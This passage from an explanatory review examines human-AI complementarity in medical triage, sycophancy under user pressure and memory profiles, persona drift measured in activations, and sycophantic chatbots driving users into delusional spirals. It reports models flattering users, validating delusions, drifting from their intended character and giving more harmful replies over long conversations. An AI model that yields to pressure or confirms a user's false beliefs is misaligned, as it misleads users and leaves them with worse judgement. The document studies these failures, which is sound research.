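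Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. A better model might ask for missing symptoms and explain its advice more clearly, but its exam scores would not measure whether it did.

Some later trials had better results, though they measured different things. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 adults in the United States one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Two led the user through defined steps, and the third had minimal instructions. Clinicians rated conversations with the two structured chatbots as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's circumstances, and more of those chatbots' users felt prepared. But no group prepared without AI, and feeling prepared doesn't mean that someone has reached a correct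 conclusion about their symptoms.

People with medical training can gain a lot from using a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, about a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students with the model did much better than those without it, but complementarity would also require them to do better than the model working alone.

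A trial that tests both standards must measure how well the person does alone, how well the system does alone, and how well they do together. Huazhong University of Science and Technology designed such a trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. Under the plan, participants first guess without help, then use either the DeepSeek model or a search engine. The plan also compares their results with those of DeepSeek alone and of doctors.

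### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. That month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its advice on how urgently a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies.

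The main test used 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department immediately). It was prompted to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

The 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses about two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, in five of 32. Both emergencies were still developing. It made no such error in 128 responses about unmistakable emergencies, which were strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. It also recommended a doctor or hospital in 64.8% of responses to cases that patients could safely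 monitor at home.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replied in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that nobody uses a health chatbot this way. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on one version of each of the 60 cases in four formats. Some formats kept the original wording, and others restated every fact in a patient's language. Two language models judged which of the four letters each free-text answer matched.

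| Wording | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged | Accuracy on all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original exam-style format | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Patient's language | Free text | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| Patient's language | One letter only | 20.8% | 84.4% |

The rate of under-triage clearly depends on the format, but the exam-style format produced the lowest rate. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural interaction restores the models' performance, and they now say that this does not hold in general. In their first experiment, on their own cases, the exam-style format had led to more under-triage. On one asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but in every run when they could write freely.

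The free-text answers explain much of the 50%. Every answer counted as under-triage matched option C, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The judges scored the main recommendation and ignored its conditions. Across all 60 cases, 60% of free-text answers made more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question.

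No patient answered questions from the models, so the experiment does not show whether letting the models ask them would have improved triage. The models also wrote a new response for each format, so a difference between formats may reflect different advice as well as different scoring, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge.

Format does not fully account for ChatGPT Health's errors either. One version of the asthma case included measurements such as oxygen level and lung function. In the original format, the six models sent this patient to the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health failed to do so in 13 of 16, so it seems to have done worse on the same task. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health themselves because it was not available in Australia. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers in their study doubted that the asthma patient needed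 emergency care in the version that described only symptoms, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about medicine.

The 51.6% figure fairly describes how one product answered 64 prompts in January 2026, but it is a poor estimate of how often the product's users receive dangerous advice. Another result from the same test is more reliable. In borderline cases, recommendations shifted in 13.3% of responses when the prompt described friends or family playing down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when it did not. The format was the same both times, so it cannot explain the difference.

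### Asking before advising

A patient's first message is often less informative than any of these written cases. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague or misleading complaint and a usable description of the problem. Doctors close this gap by taking the patient's history. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

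In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tested three models on four scripted conversations that began with short, misspelled messages. In one, the patient writes that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. They reveal only later that they have diabetes, have skipped their insulin and are breathing strangely, which together suggest ketoacidosis. The researchers ran each conversation with and without an instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, correct unsafe plans, recommend a level of care and write a summary for a clinician.

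In nine of 12 conversations without the instruction, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. With the instruction, they never did. Many of the original replies also contained questions, but below the advice, where a sick person might not read them. But when one patient opened by saying that their chest hurt, all three models responded with warnings and questions even without the instruction, so their caution seems to depend on how alarming the first message sounds.

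Models that asked questions earlier did not necessarily ask the right one. The scripted patient reveals the diabetes at a scheduled point whatever the model does, so Hua and colleagues also had a language model play a patient who disclosed medical facts only when asked. Diabetes came up before the scheduled point in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. In a similar test about a swollen calf, where the danger was a blood clot, the models found out about a recent long car journey all six times. They may have learned to ask about travel when a leg swells but not about diabetes when someone vomits.

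Every model recognised the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin. The missing skill was finding out a fact that the patient did not realise was important, much like the stairs in Elena's case. The study used four cases and ran each combination once, so it can show that this failure occurs but not how common it is. Most of the conversations still ended with cautious advice.

### When people improve on the assistant

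People did add something in an experiment with a flight manual. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) asked 112 people without relevant experience nine questions about a manual of more than 400 pages. Participants had the manual on one side of the screen and a chatbot on the other, and earned a bonus for correct answers. For each message, a search program found the five most relevant passages and passed them to one of three Llama models, with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters.

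With all three models, people using the assistant scored significantly higher than the assistant alone, when it was given each question once. People using the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as those using the largest model, although the largest model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one when each worked alone. Most participants began by pasting in the question. If that failed, they split it into parts or gave the assistant a useful passage from the manual.

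This tests only half of complementarity, because no group worked without the assistant. People with the manual and an ordinary text search might have done as well. The assistant also had just one attempt at each question, while participants could try again. A program that rephrased its own failed searches might have closed some of the gap.

### Why some pairs do better than others

The flight-manual and medical experiments differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results, though neither experiment varied these one at a time. One difference is that participants could check an answer by opening the flight manual at the relevant page, whereas a patient cannot look up whether their own headache is meningitis. Checking also requires some understanding. When asked how long it takes to turn a plane around, the assistant often gave the time for a full circle, and many participants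 did not notice that turning around takes half a circle.

The tasks also differed in who had to find the important facts. A pasted question already indicated what to look for, whereas participants in the medical trial had to decide which symptoms to mention. Froma and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with a related finding that combining people with AI tends to lower performance on decisions and raise it on more open-ended tasks.

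Expertise probably helps with both problems, since a medical student knows which symptoms matter and can often tell when a diagnosis does not fit. But experts can still follow bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in a test of 46 doctors who assess skin conditions. The doctors were not warned in the invitation that some of the model's answers were wrong.

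Finally, a weak assistant is easier to improve on. The two smaller models in the flight-manual experiment gained more from human help than the largest one, while the medical models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Suppose the system in the earlier example solves 95 problems instead of 80, and only the person solves another three. To do better than the system alone, the person would have to choose correctly in more than 94% of the cases that only one of them gets right. As models improve, complementarity may therefore become rarer on tasks with a clear answer, even while people with an assistant do better than before.

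Some of these differences come from design. Lahore University of Management Sciences is recruiting for a trial, *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, that compares a standard chatbot with a new interface. The interface is meant to fix two problems from earlier studies, in which people described their symptoms incompletely and misread the advice. If people do better with the new interface, that would show that design can recover some of the loss, but they would still have to do better than people who search the web.

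## Whether the system keeps its character and judgement

Elena's assistant advised against a 45-minute connection in Rome, and she replied sharply that she had done it before. The assistant's next response should depend on what she adds. If she writes that the airline has moved the first flight an hour earlier, she now has 105 minutes to change planes, so the assistant should withdraw its warning. If she instead asks for shorter answers because she is on her phone, it should shorten the warning without softening it. If she only repeats, more angrily, that she has done it before, the assistant has no new reason to think the connection is safe.

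An assistant can therefore change during a conversation by updating on new evidence, adapting to the user's style or needs, or giving way to pressure. Giving way is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Elena can still choose the flight, and the assistant can book it at her request without being sycophantic, but it would be sycophantic to tell her that the connection is safe.

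### Evidence and pressure

Bayesian updating, which assistance games use to infer a person's goal, also shows why repeating an objection should count for little. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure of an answer, and users object to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The first objection should lower its confidence to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.06), or 75%. A second, angrier objection should not lower it further if the user was equally likely to repeat the objection whether the answer was right or wrong.

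In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) measure the effects of evidence and pressure separately in 36 scenarios. Each scenario fixes one claim, such as that a patient should receive antibiotics, and comes in four versions, with or without a relevant new fact and with or without someone pressing for a conclusion. The effect of pressure is the average change it causes across the versions with and without the fact. They calculate the effect of evidence the same way. Their comparisons of small open models shifted with details such as the reply format, so a single score for resistance to pressure can mislead. Instructions to resist pressure sometimes made a model move away from the conclusion the person wanted, which is still a response to pressure.

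*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports paired tests on four small models. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer without evidence and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered wrongly, it received a reference note with evidence for the correct answer, such as a passage on Max Bruch's first violin concerto after it had named Tchaikovsky as the composer. On average, the models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their correct answers and corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong ones. They made fewer corrections when the same note was presented as the user's own claim.

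Larger models also change their answers when challenged. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked only "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false.

A change after a bare question is not always a failure, because the model may have found its own mistake. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged every answer that four small models gave to multiple-choice questions. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $k$ the share of right answers the model then abandons, and $c$ the share of wrong answers it repairs. The challenge changes accuracy by

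$$\Delta=(1-a)c-ak,$$

which is positive when $a<c/(c+k)$.

When Qwen3-4B had only 96 tokens to respond to a challenge, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy did not change significantly. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. Since 66% of its first answers were right, accuracy rose by $0.34\times43.2-0.66\times13.6$, or 5.7 points. At those rates, the same challenge would lower accuracy on any set of questions where the model was already right more than 76% of the time. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose, so it must abandon a smaller share of them to benefit from the challenge.

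### When the system knows the user

These tests begin with a fresh conversation, but Elena's assistant has weeks of history and a saved memory. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this information could affect its replies. Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery that protects the user's positive self-image. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, such as explaining a tourist tax only in terms that suit the user's inferred politics.

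Thirty-eight students at US colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for about two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. Jain and colleagues then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from posts on an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?". The models answered with no context, with a student's conversation history, or with a memory profile, a summary of the student drawn from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

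| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with real history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Memory profiles had the largest effect on sycophancy in three models, but GPT 5.1 did not become significantly more sycophantic with either kind of context. The full history affected Llama 4 Scout, but the profile did not. Llama 4 Scout's figure is less certain than the others because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the real histories, and the researchers excluded those cases.

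The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, so the instruction may have caused part of the increase. Synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the participant also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini.

In the test of perspective sycophancy, participants rated how closely explanations of US policy by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini matched their own views, on a four-point scale. Giving the model a participant's history made no significant difference on its own. The match improved only when the model could infer the participant's politics. Explanations from a model with a very accurate picture of the participant scored about a quarter to half a point higher than those from a model that had inferred nothing. It is a matter of judgement whether that much mirroring is excessive, because this test had no rough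 standard like the forum's verdicts on the dilemmas.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a more controlled comparison, using invented users. They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A model that agrees with a valid claim therefore does not lose marks. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented user, and varied what came before the message:

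| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same user | +6.97 points |
| Profile of a different user | little change |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Long conversation about science, maths and coding | −1.45 points |
| Profile of the same user, then the long technical conversation | +2.42 points |

Neither length nor the mere presence of a profile can therefore explain the effect of a matching profile. Personal conversation has a smaller effect of its own, even when it comes from a different user. The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

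In both studies, a profile was riskier than a long history. Impersonal context increased sycophancy in some of the models Jain and colleagues tested, but slightly reduced it in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that Jain and colleagues used general chats, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues used technical questions and answers. The much larger increases in Jain's study may be due to the instruction to personalise, the stricter test or the choice of models. Neither study measures how often commercial memory systems cause sycophancy, since both used profiles built by the researchers.

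The user's manner also affected how often the models agreed inappropriately. Without any profile, the 14 models did so with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it.

### Persona drift

Companies train their models to play a particular character, usually a helpful and honest assistant. *Claude's constitution*, for instance, describes the character Anthropic intends for its general-access Claude models. Persona drift is a gradual move away from this character during a conversation, and it can happen even when nobody is disputing an answer.

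Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this movement in a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. They told three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters, from lawyers to ghosts, and asked every character the same 240 questions. A judge model discarded replies that did not fit the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining replies for each character, and did the same for replies the models gave as themselves. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the averages:

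$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{characters}}.$$

The projection $\langle h,v\rangle$ measures how far a reply's activations $h$ lie along the direction $v$. The higher the value, the more the model is acting as its usual assistant rather than as some other character.

The characters differed from one another most along a direction very similar to this axis, with evaluators and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. Moving the activations along the axis also changed behaviour. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was a language model called Qwen. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience.

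Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI is conscious. The strongest effects came from messages in which the user revealed emotional distress, demanded that the model reflect on its own workings or describe its experiences, or asked it to write in a particular author's voice.

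The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest message rather than on a slow build-up. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, a run of practical questions brought Qwen back to its usual character. A long conversation about feelings therefore keeps a model away from that character largely because each new message is about feelings.

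Distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful replies on the next turn, between 0.39 and 0.52. The character also mattered, since a model playing a demon gave more harmful replies than one playing an angel at about the same distance. More generally, safeguards can weaken over several turns.

### Capping the movement

Activation capping limits how far a model can move from the assistant end. At chosen layers of the network, it replaces the activations $h$ with

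$$h-v\cdot\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\big),$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5 and a reply is at 3, the formula adds $2v$ and moves the reply to 5. A reply at 7 stays where it is. Despite its name, the cap works as a floor.

Lu and colleagues tried many settings for the cap on Qwen and Llama. The best ones cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts designed to provoke them, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without the cap, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so more than a quarter would still succeed with it. The researchers chose the settings using the same tests, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

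The evidence that capping helps in ordinary conversations is weaker, because it comes from a few cases. In one, a user who believed they were awakening a conscious AI mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen was more measured and did not encourage the belief. None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and most of the users were simulated.

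*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a different test and found drift in coding sessions, which had seemed safe. The study collected 57 long sessions from users of Claude Code and Codex, most of them software work. It copied each session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. In a new conversation, a model typically says that it has no preferences. After one very long session, 17 of 23 models gave answers that were at least 0.3 points less assistant-like, on a scale from 0 to 3, than their answers after filler text of the same length.

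The shift was present at the first checkpoint and did not grow as the sessions went on. Compacting the early messages did not remove it. Its size is uncertain, because five judge models disagreed even about whether the average shift across all the sessions was positive. The shift also varies widely among newer models. Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

These findings are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, who measured replies to the coding questions themselves. A coding task may keep a model in its usual character but still affect how it answers a personal question afterwards. Naming a favourite language is harmless, but in the long session four Claude models also more often broke an instruction to output a single command with no introduction.

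Models also depart from roles that a developer assigns in written instructions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested cause is that the instructions influence the model less as the rest of the text grows.

### Where long conversations settle

A model can also develop its own habits over a conversation and pick up its partner's. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied this in 20-turn debates between language models on 20 controversial topics. An attractor state is a stable pattern that a conversation tends to settle into regardless of topic. When two copies of the same model debated, they started much like other pairs but ended in a style characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping still saw this when they removed the instruction to take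 opposite sides.

In a well-known earlier case, Anthropic saw over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 move from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges made up largely of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy answered the other's positive tone with a slightly more positive one.

When Ko and Geiping had two different models talk to each other, the models' final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model talked to a copy of itself. Some models moved further towards their partners than others. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it usually does and 1 means it ends where its partner usually does, Claude Haiku moved 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, and GPT-4o mini's partners became more flattering.

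No humans took part, and people interrupt, change the subject and leave, so the results apply most directly to agents that work with other agents for long periods. They also show that a model can take on a partner's manner without being asked, which makes a similar effect with human partners plausible, though untested.

### Too firm to correct

An assistant that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on a test that counts only how often it gives in to pressure. It would also keep warning Elena about a 45-minute connection even after the airline had moved her flight.

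In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found signs of this problem in current models. They gave models exam questions with a statement that contradicted the model's own answer, attributed either to the user or to a source described as reliable, such as a textbook. In half the cases the model had been wrong and the statement was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted the reliable source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Much of Opus's apparent resistance to users is therefore a general tendency to keep its original answer.

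Shapira and colleagues conclude that when models agree with a user's factual errors, they are updating in the ordinary way but giving the user's word too much weight. On this view, a model can reasonably revise its answer if the evidence available at the time supports the change, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. Their models agreed with users about as often when only a private grader would see the answer, which suggests that the models weren't trying to please someone. Training on users' approval could still be the reason they give the user's word too much weight.

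The two behaviours also depend partly on the same weights. In two small models, the researchers removed 1,000 of the billions of weights, chosen to reduce sycophancy. The models then also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, although their general abilities barely changed. When the researchers selected weights using reliable sources alone, about a third were the same as in the original selection, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated that selection on new examples.

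Training a model against sycophancy can also make it reject valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned to resist users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of the correct answers that users offered. Ma, Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to stick to its answers on a fact-checking task. The rate at which it abandoned correct answers fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones when given evidence fell by about 50 points. When they then trained each model on examples of both keeping correct answers and correcting wrong ones, the two behaviours still did not improve together in seven of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

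Allowing a model to reason may help more than training it to resist. When Qwen3-4B gave short replies, Lee could stop it from abandoning right answers by altering its activations, but it then almost stopped correcting wrong ones too. When it gave longer replies with its activations unaltered, it corrected far more wrong answers and abandoned only slightly more right ones. The largest model in the study had eight billion parameters, so it is unknown whether this holds for large models.

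Fixing a model's character too firmly has a similar drawback. A novelist who asks for a rough, ironic voice needs the model to move away from the assistant end of the axis. Lu and colleagues set the cap near the average position of an ordinary assistant reply, so it probably adjusts many replies that have not drifted. With the cap on, Qwen could still play a role while declining its harmful parts. However, none of the four capability tests included fiction, where a loss would be most likely to show.

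## Effects on what users believe and decide

If the assistant gives in and tells Elena that a 45-minute connection in Rome is safe, she may believe it and stop looking for a later flight. Using an interactive system should not leave a person with less accurate beliefs, or less able to weigh evidence and decide by their own values, than if they had not used it. The system still meets this requirement if Elena ignores a clear warning and misses her flight.

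Accurate replies are not enough to meet it. Suppose Elena says that the connection looks fine, and the assistant truthfully answers that both gates are in the same terminal and that the first flight landed early on Monday. If the assistant leaves out that the flight was late on ten of the last thirty days, her estimate of the risk will be worse than it could have been.

### True examples that mislead

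An experiment by Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, shows how this can happen. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 their current guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another example that fitted the true rule. These are the results for four of the five groups:

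| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

For someone who guessed "up by two", 8-10-12 was a valid example but could not reveal the mistake. A random example such as 2-8-14 would have revealed it. Without instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm the guess. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating, which makes the comparison of confidence less certain, but the gap in confidence is too large for dropout to explain. The task was short and nothing depended on the answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about beliefs that people care about.

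### A model of the delusional spiral

In the number task, the chatbot responded to a guess over three rounds. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled what happens over a hundred. The user in their model wants to know whether something is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

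1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The system privately draws two relevant facts, such as two news headlines. If vaccines are safe, each headline is reassuring with probability 3/5 and worrying with probability 2/5. If they are dangerous, these probabilities are reversed.
3. The system reports one headline. With probability $\pi$ it is sycophantic, and makes whichever report most increases the user's confidence in the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it is impartial, and picks one of the two real headlines at random.
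4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the system is always impartial.

A delusional spiral is a conversation in which the user grows more confident in something false. Chandra and colleagues call it catastrophic if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds.

Suppose vaccines are safe, and the undecided user begins by saying that she has doubts about the flu shot. The system draws one reassuring headline and one worrying one. An impartial system is equally likely to report either, but a sycophantic one reports the worrying one. Her probability that vaccines are dangerous then becomes

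$$\frac{0.5\times 3/5}{0.5\times 3/5+0.5\times 2/5}=0.6.$$

She is therefore more likely to voice the same worry in the next round, and the system is more likely to support it. A second worrying report raises her probability to 69%. She reaches 99% once she has received 12 more worrying reports than reassuring ones. The system has no goal of persuading her that vaccines are dangerous. If she had begun by saying they were safe, the same process would probably have made her confident of the truth.

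Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy $\pi$. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial system and became more common as $\pi$ rose. The increase was significant even when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users ended up sure of the falsehood, because the replies then contained no information about vaccines. A system that made up reports at random also caused some spirals, but fewer, since its errors did not follow the user's opinions.

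### When the system can report only truths

In the simulations, preventing the system from inventing anything reduced catastrophic spirals but did not eliminate them, because the system could still select which true facts to report.

The numbers in the model show why. When the user voices a worry, at least one of the two true headlines is worrying 64% of the time, so a fully sycophantic but truthful system can support her that often. An impartial system would do so 40% of the time. When she says that vaccines are safe, the truthful sycophant gives her a worrying headline only if both are worrying, which happens 16% of the time. If $p$ is her confidence that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that the next report is worrying is

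$$0.64p+0.16(1-p)=0.16+0.48p.$$

This exceeds one half once $p$ is above about 71%, and true reports then support her false belief more often than they count against it. If the conversation continued indefinitely, her chance of reaching 99% would be about 15%, compared with 0.8% with an impartial system.

### When the user suspects sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the system may be sycophantic, but not how often. The user estimates the rate from the system's replies while working out whether vaccines are safe. Catastrophic spirals became much rarer at every level of sycophancy, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial system when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher levels, the user noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the system's replies.

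This suspicious user was more vulnerable when the system could state only true facts than when it could make facts up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy than invented ones.

The remaining effect is small, however. If a user starts undecided and her uncertainty about the system is accurate, a general result about Bayesian updating limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood to about 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the increases can be small, but point out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

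### From ideal reasoners to real people

The large effects in the model depend mainly on the user's false assumption that the system is impartial, since her reasoning is otherwise perfect. The effects also depend on her having no other source of information, such as a doctor, a newspaper or a friend.

Her initial belief also matters. Few people begin a conversation thinking there is a 50% chance that they are about to save the world. Someone who gives an idea a probability of 1 in 1,000 would need 29 more supporting reports than opposing ones to reach 99%, and would seldom mention the idea at all. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer but does not change the pattern across conditions.

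The model shows that a user can spiral without thinking carelessly, but it cannot show how often real people spiral or whether those who spiral reason this way. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That is reasonable for someone whose only source of information is the chatbot, but real people can get a second opinion, lose interest or refuse to be persuaded, any of which could protect them better than perfect reasoning.

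### Distorted judgement in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of these problems in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They then rated each conversation for three kinds of disempowerment potential:

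- **Reality distortion potential** is the risk that a conversation leads the user to false beliefs. In a severe case, the assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgement distortion potential** arises when the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking it to decide whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion potential** arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to a partner during a break-up.

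To protect privacy, language models, rather than the researchers, read the conversations. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest and described the behaviour in them. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without verbatim quotations.

Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked, published these approximate rates:

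| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but if the observed rate held, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

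These rates are estimates. On a set that people also labelled, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a fairly loose test with only four levels, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

Conversations with reality distortion potential partly resemble the spiral in the model. Typically, the user sought confirmation, the assistant gave it, and the user built on it. In most groups, the potential increased as the conversation went on. For values and actions, it usually stayed level as users kept coming back with questions.

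Assistants rarely invented facts, which fits the finding that a system can mislead without inventing anything. But they most often misled users by simply validating their claims, with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain", rather than by selecting which facts to report. In the model, the user learns only from reported facts, whereas many real users seem to have treated the assistant's agreement as evidence.

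### Potential and harm

A rating of disempowerment potential describes a conversation, but any harm would occur in the user's beliefs and life. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a patient's reliance on a doctor, who controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. The doctor could mislead the patient, but most patients are better off relying on doctors. Similarly, someone who sends a break-up message written by Claude may agree with all of it.

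Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had led to harm, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition.

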